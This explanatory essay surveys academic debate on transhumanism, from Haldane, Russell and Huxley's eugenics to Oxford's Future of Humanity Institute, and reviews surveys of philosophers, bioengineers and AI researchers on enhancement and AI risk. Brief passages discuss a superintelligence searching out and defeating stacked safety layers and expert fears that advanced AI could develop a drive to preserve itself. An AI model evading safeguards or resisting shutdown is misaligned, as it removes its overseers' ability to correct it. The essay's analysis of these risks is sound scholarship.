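# Transhumanism in academic thought: what scholars have argued and expected about human enhancement and AI

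## What transhumanism is and how it entered the universities

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. The word also refers to the social movement that promotes this view. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, defines transhumanism by two claims, that science and technology could fundamentally improve the human condition and that it is desirable for them to do so. Some people reject only one of these claims. A biologist may think that nobody will ever live for three hundred years but see nothing wrong with trying. A bioconservative, who opposes using technology to change human nature even where it is safe, may think such a lifespan quite likely and want to prevent it.

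*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) starts with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who searched for a herb of immortality, and continues through the alchemists and Francis Bacon to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher who wondered whether the human lifespan had any fixed limit. Dunér is wary of tracing transhumanism back so far, because a definition wide enough to include Gilgamesh includes nearly everything. In the 1920s, working scientists proposed more specific ways of changing human bodies and minds, and critics immediately objected that the wrong people would control these methods.

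### Enhancement and therapy

Human enhancement raises a capacity above its normal level, whereas therapy treats a disorder. Using a drug to restore memory in a patient with dementia is therapy, while using one to sharpen a healthy student's memory is enhancement. Radical enhancement goes far beyond anything humans have had, such as a lifespan of many centuries. Although the distinction between therapy and enhancement is harder to draw than it looks, it matters morally to many people, who think that the sick are entitled to medical treatment but that nobody is entitled to enhancement.

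A vaccine gives a healthy child an immunity that children normally get only by catching the disease. This is enhancement under a strict reading of the definition, yet hardly anyone regards a measles vaccine as transhumanism. We could count disease prevention as therapy instead, but age is the largest risk factor for cancer, heart disease and dementia, so a drug that slowed ageing would also count as therapy, however long its users lived.

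Eyeglasses seem easier to classify, since they bring a short-sighted person up to normal vision, but the answer depends on whose vision counts as normal. Nearly everyone loses the ability to focus on small print by their fifties, so reading glasses give a sixty-year-old better vision than is normal at sixty. If we use a young adult as the standard instead, giving an eighty-year-old the heart and muscles of a twenty-five-year-old is also therapy, and that is a large part of what transhumanists want.

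Growth hormone raises a different problem. Two boys might each be on course for an adult height of 160 centimetres, one because a tumour has stopped his body from making the hormone, the other because he is healthy but has short parents. Injections might help both, and without them both would face the same disadvantages. Under the distinction between treatment and enhancement, a doctor would treat only the first boy, though neither chose the cause of his height. The US Food and Drug Administration departed from this distinction in 2003, when it approved the hormone for otherwise healthy children who are among the shortest one percent or so.

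The line between treatment and enhancement is vague, but it still separates clear cases, such as insulin for a diabetic and a lifespan of five hundred years. Borderline cases do undermine the use of the line as a moral argument by itself, so someone who objects to an enhancement has to give a reason other than that it is an enhancement.

### Transhuman, posthuman and posthumanist

A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, with at least one capacity far beyond the human maximum. A transhuman is a person partway there, with capacities that technology has pushed past the normal range but who is still recognisably human. Because a single capacity is enough, a woman of ordinary intelligence who lives to six hundred would be posthuman. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every domain, would also be posthuman if humans made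 it. The definition does not require it to have once been a person or to care about people.

Critical posthumanism is a school in the humanities that questions the idea of "the human" itself. Its scholars ask who has counted as human and what the category leaves out. It has no programme of enhancement and shares little with transhumanism beyond vocabulary. Dunér reports that the literary scholar Cary Wolfe distrusts transhumanism because he sees it as the heir of Renaissance and Enlightenment ideals of perfectibility, rationality and agency. His objection is therefore that transhumanists are too humanist. Bostrom traces transhumanism to the same ideals, but is proud of that ancestry. Even specialists do not always distinguish the terms. Dunér notes a text in which Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of science and society, uses "posthuman" and "transhuman" interchangeably.

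### Daedalus and Icarus

On 4 February 1923 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge society. He begins the expanded text, *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (Haldane, 1924), by recalling a battle in 1915 in which the smoke and shell-bursts looked like the protagonists and the men like their servants. Haldane asks whether the novelist Samuel Butler was right that machines would take over one human activity after another and finally replace humanity as master of the planet. He then turns to biology, where he expected the next great inventions.

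Haldane presents some of his predictions as an essay that "a rather stupid undergraduate" reads to his supervisor 150 years in the future. In this invented history, biologists produce the first child grown outside a body in 1951. France produces 60,000 such children a year by 1968, and by the student's time fewer than 30 percent of children in his country are born from a womb. One ovary, kept alive in fluid, supplies eggs for up to twenty years, so society can pick a small number of parents for each generation. The student reports startling gains, from more first-class music to fewer convictions for theft. Speaking for himself, Haldane expected factories to make a complete synthetic diet within about 120 years. He thought England might run on windmills in 400 years, with the surplus energy stored as liquid hydrogen. He also expected physiologists to find chemical ways to control the passions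 and prolong women's youth. He imagined that without disease people would die as they fall asleep, at the end of a finished life, but he did not predict immortality.

Haldane also argued that every biological invention begins as a perversion and ends as a ritual. Someone who had never heard of milking would find it indecent to drink a cow's secretions, but we find milk wholesome. Revulsion at artificial wombs would then be evidence only that they are new. This argument works well against anyone who objects only out of revulsion. But Haldane drew his examples from inventions that people kept, so he left out practices that people found disgusting and rightly gave up.

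Haldane predicted the direction of change better than its timing. The first birth after fertilisation in a laboratory came in 1978, and that child still grew in her mother's womb. He also doubted that induced radioactivity had a commercial future, about three decades before the first nuclear power stations.

Haldane wrote that the prospect was hopeful only if mankind could adjust its morality to its powers. He thought applied science would bring this about by magnifying an injustice until people could no longer bear it and put an end to it. His example was war, which modern weapons had made so destructive that governments had formed the League of Nations. He allowed that it might take "another world-war or two" to convert the majority.

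The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) that long experience of statesmen had made him sceptical of this mechanism. He argued that science helps those in power carry out their purposes more fully, and that because the purposes of those now in power are mainly evil, science at present does harm. His argument did not depend on the science failing. He deferred to Haldane on the biology and asked who would administer it.

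Russell's answers were grim and rather funny. Governments would acquire the right to sterilise people they considered unfit to be parents. They would begin with "imbecility" and in time would treat opposition to the government as proof of it. Breeding for better types would produce the types that an average official admires, because officials would run the programmes instead of the reformers who proposed them. Russell pictured prime ministers and bishops fathering half the next generation. Physiologists would learn to set temperament by injection, and an oligarchy would give its own children the disposition to command and the children of workers the disposition to obey. He also considered a benign use of the technique, in which a secret society of physiologists kidnaps the world's rulers and injects them with benevolence. But the physiologists would already have to be benevolent, or they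 would sell injections of ferocity to the army.

That circle threatens any plan to improve people's motives with a technology that unimproved people control, and Haldane's only reply is his faith in pressure. Over the next decades eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children, went as Russell had expected. American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, by Bostrom's figure, and the German programme led to the murder of millions. Still, Russell's second premise was about the rulers of his own day. His conclusion does not follow for any time or country where that premise is false, and he acknowledged that the added power is a gain where the purposes are good.

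### Bernal, Huxley and eugenics

Haldane proposed to change humanity mainly by selecting who would become parents. J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer, was more willing to rebuild the body. His 1929 book, *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, names three obstacles in its title. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) describes the World as the material forces that science helps to overcome, with space travel as the boldest example, and the Flesh as the body, whose future Bernal traced from basic medicine to machines that preserve a brain after the rest has died. The Devil is our own desires and confusions, which Bernal thought were the hardest obstacle because psychology was hardly more advanced than physics had been in Aristotle's time.

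If people got past all three, the result would be "virtually a new species or several new species", which we would now call posthumans. Bernal gave this scheme or something like it about an even chance. His Devil resembles the lack of kindliness that worried Russell, but Bernal thought it might stop the project, while Russell thought it made the project's success something to fear.

Most people know this debate through Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), which combines artificial wombs with a state that uses drugs and conditioning to manage its subjects' moods. Bostrom objects that the rulers in the novel use technology to stunt people rather than enhance them. He is right, but this does not answer Russell's point, because Russell never assumed that rulers would want to enhance their subjects.

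Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist, the first director-general of UNESCO and the brother of the novelist Aldous Huxley, gave transhumanism its name. According to Dunér, he sketched a new religion for the future in February 1951 and called it Transhumanism. His essay *Transhumanism*, published in 1957 and reprinted by a Polish ethics journal in 2015, defines the belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley wanted better education, more attractive towns, population control and techniques of spiritual development, because he thought that even the most fortunate people live far below their capacity. The essay does not discuss implants or cryonics.

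Dunér reconstructs the reasoning behind the essay from Huxley's other writings. Huxley believed that natural selection had stopped producing major advances, and that the evolution of man was the only large-scale progress of the last ten million years. Because humans now understand the process, he argued, they have become, in the essay's phrase, "managing director" of evolution, and they cannot refuse the job. The argument has two weaknesses. First, as Dunér points out, Huxley defined progress as growing control over the environment and independence of it, and by that definition humans could hardly fail to rank highest. Second, even if we are responsible for where evolution goes because our actions steer it, it does not follow that we ought to drive it further.

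Huxley was also a committed eugenicist. Huxley (1924), in *Eugenics and heredity*, argued publicly for eugenics on the ground that hereditary traits resist change. He became a fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925 and was its president from 1959 to 1962, after he published his essay on transhumanism. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, record that in 1927 he signed a circular asking Britain's geneticists to join the Eugenics Society, which was then campaigning for a law to permit the sterilisation of people it called mentally unfit. Parliament rejected the bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. In the 1957 essay, Huxley still called for "quality of people, not mere quantity".

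Haldane's record is more mixed. He sat on the founding council of Oxford University's eugenics society in 1913. In the 1920s he attacked the class prejudice of British eugenicists and compared what Americans did in the name of eugenics to the Inquisition's use of the gospels. The historian Diane Paul, cited by Aylward and colleagues, nonetheless finds that he always took the value of a "socially responsible eugenics" for granted. Russell, despite his satire, called reducing "imbecility" a most desirable object. Hopeful and fearful writers of the 1920s largely shared this aim but disagreed about who could be trusted to pursue it.

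Historians disagree about whether today's transhumanism descends from Huxley's, and Dunér sets out their positions. Alison Bashford sees a clear line from one to the other, with the main difference being that individual choice now matters more. Elise Bohan calls the link an error, and Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer, calls it a misunderstanding. Dunér observes that Bohan builds on remarks by Vita-More and the philosopher Max More. As leaders of the present movement, these two may well prefer not to trace it to Huxley, who was president of the Eugenics Society. Dunér argues that Huxley helped to form the way of thinking as well as the word. Huxley's 1957 essay partly supports this. It contains the full idea that humanity should take charge of its own evolution, but not the technological means or the individual's right to remake his or her own body. Present-day critics make the separate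 charge that eugenic assumptions survive in the movement.

### From the Extropians to Oxford

After 1945, Nazi crimes discredited eugenics, and with it the hope of improving humanity through central planning. Bostrom writes that optimists put their faith in space travel, medicine and computers, and that for some decades transhumanist themes appeared mainly in science fiction.

These ideas came back as a philosophy around 1990 with Max More and the Extropians, a loose circle, much of it in California, that met through a magazine and an email list. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a web page on the history of the word "transhumanism", traces its modern sense to More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute. The Extropians wanted longer lives, sharper minds and very little government. They left each person to decide what to become, whereas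 Huxley had spoken of the species transcending itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Their programme was unlikely to win over philosophy departments. More admired the scientific revolution so much that he proposed restarting the calendar from 1620, the year of Bacon's *Novum Organum*, as Dunér records.

In 1998, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce, who argues that biotechnology should abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. They hoped to make transhumanism respectable among academics. The *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, started the same year. In 2004 Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes set up the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which became the journal's publisher. The journal published Bostrom's history of the movement in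 2005. Transhumanists could publish there at length and be cited, but without the standing that comes from persuading editors who do not already agree.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, initially for three years, with a staff of philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists. In 2009 Oxford University Press published *Human Enhancement*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the Oxford ethicist Julian Savulescu. It included opponents such as the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel alongside advocates, so students could now encounter enhancement as an ordinary problem in applied ethics. Theologians also joined the debate. Dunér judges that philosophy and theology have produced perhaps the richest work on the subject, and a good part of it is hostile.

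The Future of Humanity Institute moved away from human enhancement. Its closing statement lists five key papers under human enhancement, the latest from 2014, and seventeen under AI safety and AI governance. This reflects Bostrom's turn towards the dangers of AI.

According to the statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The faculty's reasons are less clear. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the institute, wrote of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", the Oxford Times reported. The same newspaper quoted Bostrom's complaint about pressure to conform in a philosophy faculty when most of the institute's researchers were no longer philosophers. In its final report, quoted by the Oxford student newspaper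 Cherwell, the institute admitted that its staff had invested too little in university politics.

All of that is one side's account. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, reproduces the university's statement, in which the university thanked the researchers and called the decision difficult but gave no reason for it. The university also said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. A conflict over administration fits the known facts best, since a freeze on hiring and fundraising will weaken any research group that depends on grants. The faculty has not explained what began the conflict.

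## What "cautious" and "enthusiastic" mean, and how scholars divide

When Nick Bostrom turned his attention to the dangers of AI, he still hoped that people would one day become posthuman. A reader could reasonably call him either an enthusiast or a pessimist, because each word combines answers to separate questions.

People who argue about transhumanism disagree about value (whether the result would be good if the technology worked as its advocates hope), feasibility (whether it will work and how soon), and danger (how much could go wrong on the way). Value and feasibility correspond to the two claims that define transhumanism, and people can accept one claim without the other. Danger is a separate matter, since someone who thinks a technology is both desirable and close may still expect it to kill us.

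### Eight scholars and three questions

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and the best-known forecaster of a merger between people and machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, called future robots our "mind children". Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, defends modest enhancement but opposes radical enhancement. Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of science, complains that ethicists treat remote possibilities as if they were about to happen. These five, Bostrom, the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Michael Sandel each give a different set of answers.

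| Scholar | Would it be good? | Will it work, and soon? | How dangerous is the way there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes, as people merge with their machines | Yes, with human-level AI by 2029 | Serious but manageable |
| Bostrom | Yes, perhaps far better than life now | Probably, at a very uncertain date | It could end humanity |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, in principle | Yes, and too soon | Almost certainly fatal with present methods |
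| Hughes | Yes, if everyone has access | Yes, over some decades | Manageable with democratic regulation |
| Sandel | No, even if it is safe | He assumes so for genetic enhancement | Not his main objection |
| Agar | Modest enhancement yes, radical no | Possibly, but he distrusts Kurzweil's schedule | High, also for people who stay unenhanced |
| Moravec | Yes, even if machines replace us | Yes, by about the middle of this century | Low, since he regards replacement as inheritance |
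| Nordmann | Too early to ask | Nobody has shown that it will | Speculation distracts from present problems |

Sandel and Yudkowsky would both stop things that Kurzweil wants, but for different reasons. If somebody found a reliable way to make a superintelligence care about people, Yudkowsky would lose his main objection. Sandel would keep his, because he objects to the wish to master what we ought to accept as a gift, however safe the method. Nordmann also counts as cautious, but he would tell both of them to spend their time on technologies that exist.

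Opponents are a more varied group than enthusiasts because doubts about value, feasibility or safety can each be enough to hold someone back, while an enthusiast usually needs favourable answers on all three. However, sceptics who doubt feasibility have less to oppose. If nothing can slow ageing, there is nothing to forbid, and they can object only to the wasted money and attention.

The answers also depend on the technology. Sandel wrote about genes and Yudkowsky writes about AI, so a reader could agree with both or neither. Agar also considers the degree of enhancement, and would welcome some extra years of life but not extra centuries.

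### The debate of 9 January 2026

Disagreement between people who share a background is a harder test of the scheme. On 9 January 2026 Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky met online to debate AI. All four were active on the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when Yudkowsky was still a strong advocate of superintelligence. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is a partisan account of the event. Its writer belongs to the "hardline pro-AI camp" and identifies the people who replied to Yudkowsky mostly just as "other participants", so Sandberg's own position is unclear.

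More argued that ageing is killing everyone now alive and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could help to stop it. Yudkowsky held that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. He described large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as black boxes because nobody understands their inner workings well enough to explain why they behave as they do. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would consider humanity's survival a success even if it meant a conventional war.

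Other participants replied that language models are only tools for building the next kind of AI, which might reason openly, as a scientist does. But if nobody has built that safe design yet, they implicitly concede Yudkowsky's warning about present designs. Even the Mindplex writer has doubts about transparent AI, reasoning that any sufficiently complex system is a black box to some degree.

Yudkowsky's opponents also defended the Swiss cheese model of safety, in which engineers stack several imperfect safeguards so that the holes in one layer rarely line up with those in the next. Airlines and hospitals have good reason to trust this model, since accidents don't result from anyone searching for the holes. An AI cleverer than its designers might search for them, and then all the layers could fail together. The model is therefore more reassuring for AI that is weak enough that people can repair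 the safeguards after a failure.

Vita-More said that the four were all good people who had known each other for decades, then added, "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer concludes that we can learn to live with AI that does not fully share our values. But four old friends have roughly equal power, whereas Yudkowsky fears a mind with far more power than anyone else.

The four hardly seem to differ on value, and they differ on feasibility mainly over whether language models lead straight to superintelligence. They split over whether to build it because they disagree about how dangerous it is, and the scheme can separate out that kind of disagreement. More's argument also reveals a gap in the scheme. He compares the danger of building AGI with the danger of not building it, so an estimate of the first danger is little help in deciding what to do without an estimate of the second.

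The comparison also depends on whom we count. If everyone now alive dies of old age, their descendants live on, but if an AI kills everyone, there will be no later generations. Someone who counts only people who exist already or will exist anyway may see little difference between these outcomes, while someone who cares whether later generations come into existence at all will see an enormous one. More and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build AI.

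### What philosophers and bioengineers think of the goal

The best evidence of philosophers' views on transhumanism is the PhilPapers Survey of October and November 2020. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. Between 1,016 and 1,113 people answered each of the three questions closest to transhumanism. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 64 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that human genetic engineering is permissible, while 19 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that it is impermissible. Forty-five percent would choose immortality and 41 percent would not. The question on mind uploading described replacing the brain with a digital emulation, and 54 percent thought that the person dies, while 27 percent thought that the person survives.

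Each question was only a few words long, so respondents had to fill in the details themselves. The question about genetic engineering did not distinguish therapy from enhancement, so a philosopher who would let doctors repair the gene for cystic fibrosis but forbid everything else could still answer "permissible". The question about immortality did not specify whether you could change your mind later or whether your friends would live as long as you. Someone who thinks uploading kills the original person may still think the upload is a good thing to create.

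Who chose to answer also matters. The organisers required a random sixth of the respondents to answer each of these questions and let everyone else volunteer. In the compulsory group, the order on immortality reversed, with 37 percent saying they would choose it and 44 percent saying they would not. The rest were undecided, unfamiliar with the issue or held some other view. That group had only about 300 members, too few for a seven-point gap to mean much, so the safest reading is that philosophers split about evenly. The compulsory group still favoured the permissibility of genetic engineering by a wide margin, and still thought by about two to one that uploading is death.

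Two further questions help to interpret these answers. Thirty-five percent of philosophers thought that a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter, a larger share than thought a person would survive uploading. Some of the resistance to uploading may therefore concern computers rather than copying. Seventy-seven percent would refuse to enter the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users whatever pleasant experiences they want, so a promise of endless pleasure alone would persuade few of them.

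These figures show philosophers' views on value and personal identity. They are not good evidence of what is feasible, because philosophers have no special knowledge of that, and the organisers did not ask whether transhumanism as a whole is a good idea. The sample also leans heavily towards English-language analytic philosophers, so it leaves out many of the theologians and critical posthumanists who have attacked the movement.

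Bioengineers would have to build many of these technologies. Evans (2024), a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, surveyed professors of bioengineering in the United States. His summary for the respondents gives neither their number nor the response rate, so the percentages call for some care. He asked how far they agreed with people receiving various changes:

| Change | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
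|---|---|---|
| Immunity to infectious disease | 83 | 9 |
| Much greater happiness | 61 | 18 |
| A healthy life of 140 years | 50 | 31 |
| Much greater intelligence | 49 | 29 |
| Much greater physical strength | 44 | 32 |
| A need for only four hours of sleep | 28 | 49 |

Nearly all of these professors accept the enhancement that most resembles a vaccine, but they disagree about those that would raise a capacity beyond anything people have now. They evidently judge enhancements one at a time. Half of them favour a healthy life of 140 years, yet 87 percent agree that part of being human is to eventually die. Unless the two questions drew quite different respondents, at least a third of the professors must hold both views. Many people seem to want a much longer life but not an endless one.

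Evans also asked about changing the genes of embryos to make children much smarter, and told the professors to assume this was safe. Two thirds agreed that the children would have an unfair advantage. Almost half agreed that it would be wrong because the children had not given permission, and only 27 percent agreed that parents should be free to have the type of child they want. Better safety testing would not answer these objections about fairness and consent. The professors were more open to enhancing themselves, and 64 percent would consider using a safe, perfected method to increase their own memory.

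### What AI researchers expect

On feasibility and danger, scholars have mostly surveyed people who work on AI. The answers vary a good deal depending on how the question is worded and who is asked.

In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Among the 170 who replied, the median date given for a 50 percent chance was 2040. Participants at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary had been far more doubtful. Of the 123 who voted there, 41 percent thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought it would take more than fifty years.

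In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, 15 percent of those contacted, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group considered the same question about every occupation, and its combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. Answers to the question about tasks also depended on its format. The forecast was a 50 percent chance within 17 years among respondents who named the year when each given probability would be reached, but within 34 years among those who estimated the probability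 for given years.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a newer forecast by a standing panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90 percent of the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

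The forecast dates 2040, 2047 and 2050 rest on different definitions of human-level AI, so they don't show that experts keep pushing it further away. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that match the typical worker in most professions, while Grace and colleagues asked about machines that beat human workers at everything. Grace and colleagues used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, and the forecast moved thirteen years earlier.

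The 2026 panel may also have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Its median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The median respondent in Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent, which is the figure newspapers repeat. The mean was 9 percent. Although 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Grace and colleagues conclude that these views are too complex for a single scale from optimism to pessimism.

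The number is also not very reliable. One group gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. An outcome cannot be less probable than one particular way of reaching it, so at least one of these medians is wrong.

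Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards alarm. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) similarly object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and that it treated AI researchers as though their expertise let them see the future. They ran their own survey in June and July 2024, with a response rate of 7.6 percent and 4,260 usable responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 11 percent of respondents named malicious use and only 3 percent existential risk.

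The two surveys are compatible, although O'Donovan and colleagues regard the 3 percent as a corrective to talk of extinction. A researcher can believe that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of destroying humanity and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. Another 4 percent named the alignment and control of AI, which the survey counted separately but which overlaps with fears of catastrophe.

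Who is surveyed can affect the results more than how the questions are worded. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 18 percent on average, but about two thirds of them had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. The 29 who replied from among the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave an average of 8 percent.

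*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a much starker example. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and 89 listeners answered a version of Grace and colleagues' extinction question before and after the event. The median answer rose from between 40 and 60 percent to between 60 and 80 percent. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Nine of the fifteen listeners who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

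AI experts who fear the path to advanced AI rarely reject the goal itself. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those invited, and asked when we should build AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 23 percent said as fast as possible, 28 percent said soon, 42 percent said eventually but not soon, and 7 percent said never. The sample is small, but it suggests that few people in the field are cautious in Sandel's way.

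Field also found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that we can always switch off, and wanted AGI early. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and put more weight on safety. The first group knew less about the concepts of AI safety research, so Field concludes that better teaching of those concepts would help. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so the survey cannot show that knowledge causes the worry.

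Beliefs about feasibility also shape estimates of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. A researcher who calls the danger small may therefore mean only that the technology will not advance very far.

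## The case that enhancement would make lives better

Forecasts of danger and timing leave open whether enhancement would be worth having if it worked. Philosophers who think so usually begin with things that nearly everybody already wants, such as good health and a clear mind. Their argument has three premises:

1. Health, mental ability and emotional range make a life go better for the person who lives it.
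2. More of these capacities, even more than any human has had, could make it go better still.
3. If the means are safe and people choose them freely, we have reason to use what makes lives go better.

Together, these claims give us a reason to develop enhancements, and in some cases to become posthuman. Hardly anyone disputes that health and mental ability are good for people. Scholars disagree about whether this stays true beyond the human range, and whether any real method would be as safe and as freely chosen as the argument requires.

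### Beyond the human range

The fullest statement of the argument is Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). Bostrom considers the capacities to stay healthy and active, to think (which for him includes appreciating music and jokes), and to enjoy life and respond fittingly to other people. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society.

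To show how much people value health, Bostrom points to their choices, such as buying cars with airbags and demanding higher pay for dangerous work. Economists use such choices to estimate how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. In the United States, the estimate is about $7 million for each death avoided.

People sound less eager for a long life when someone asks them directly. In one survey that Bostrom cites, only 27 percent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 percent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people answered the first question to show that they had come to terms with death, and treated the second as a practical choice. The wording could also explain the difference, since the surveyors asked people to answer the first question from their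 own expectations of old age. Many probably pictured themselves frail, while the second question described habits that might keep them well. Both answers concern a life of about a century, which some people already reach without enhancement.

Bostrom argues that mental abilities beyond the current human range would probably be worth having, because gains still seem worthwhile at the top of that range. He observes that gifted musicians usually work harder at music than people with no ear for it. He takes this to suggest that musicality and intelligence don't work like money, which matters less to people the more they have. Bostrom admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that some musicians may be gifted because they cared about music from the start. The extrapolation also gets weaker the further it goes beyond the human range. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025), in *Differentiating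 Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, give the example of memory. Almost anyone would like to improve it, but someone who could never forget a heartbreak might find perfect recall a punishment.

Posthuman emotions are harder still to judge. Bostrom compares us to children, who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), he also compares us to chimpanzees, who cannot understand what it is like to be human. He answers the worry that posthumans would enjoy things that mean nothing to us by arguing that their experiences could already be values for us, although we cannot yet appreciate them. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and thought about it clearly. But our ignorance of posthuman experiences is no evidence that they are good, and we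 might recoil from them if we knew them perfectly.

Bostrom concludes that we have reason to explore becoming posthuman, provided that society avoids catastrophes that would end humanity or ruin its prospects, and gives everyone the chance to become posthuman without forcing anyone to. He would not accept posthumans simply replacing the people alive today.

### From a reason to a duty

The British philosopher John Harris goes further than Bostrom. In *Getting better all the time*, a summary of his 2007 book *Enhancing Evolution*, he argues that we have a moral duty to make people healthier, cleverer and longer-lived. He bases this on our duties to do good and avoid harm, because a child who goes without a beneficial enhancement is more vulnerable and less able to lead a full life. One of his examples is the biologist David Baltimore's research on making cells resistant to HIV and cancer.

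Harris has a good reply to the objection about consent, which many of the bioengineering professors in Evans's survey shared. Babies do not consent to vaccination either, and they cannot consent to going without an enhancement any more than to receiving one. So lack of consent cannot settle the matter by itself. It may still matter more when people disagree about whether a change is a benefit, as they would about a bolder temperament, than when nearly everyone would want the change.

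A reviewer in The New Atlantis (2008) complains that Harris makes redesigning ourselves sound routine by arguing that books and glasses already enhance us. Harris's comparison does refute the view that enhancement is always wrong. But it helps little in judging a particular new enhancement, because we lack the long experience with it that we have with books and glasses.

In 2001 the ethicist Julian Savulescu applied the argument to choosing children. A couple using IVF may have several embryos and some genetic information about each. His principle of procreative beneficence holds that they should select the child expected to have the best life. He counted genes for intelligence as relevant to that choice, and would allow the selection even if it increased social inequality.

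Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu confuses having a reason with having an obligation. Even the best parents do not do everything they think would be best for their children, and we do not usually think they have done wrong. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, speak of "a significant moral reason", which other reasons could outweigh. This largely answers the objection but makes the principle weaker than their title suggests.

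Sparrow also argues that parents who followed the principle would become complicit in racism and homophobia. Where gay people are mistreated, a straight child may have better prospects, so the principle would require parents who could choose to have a straight child. Savulescu and Kahane also rely on expected well-being, so they would need a further premise to avoid this result.

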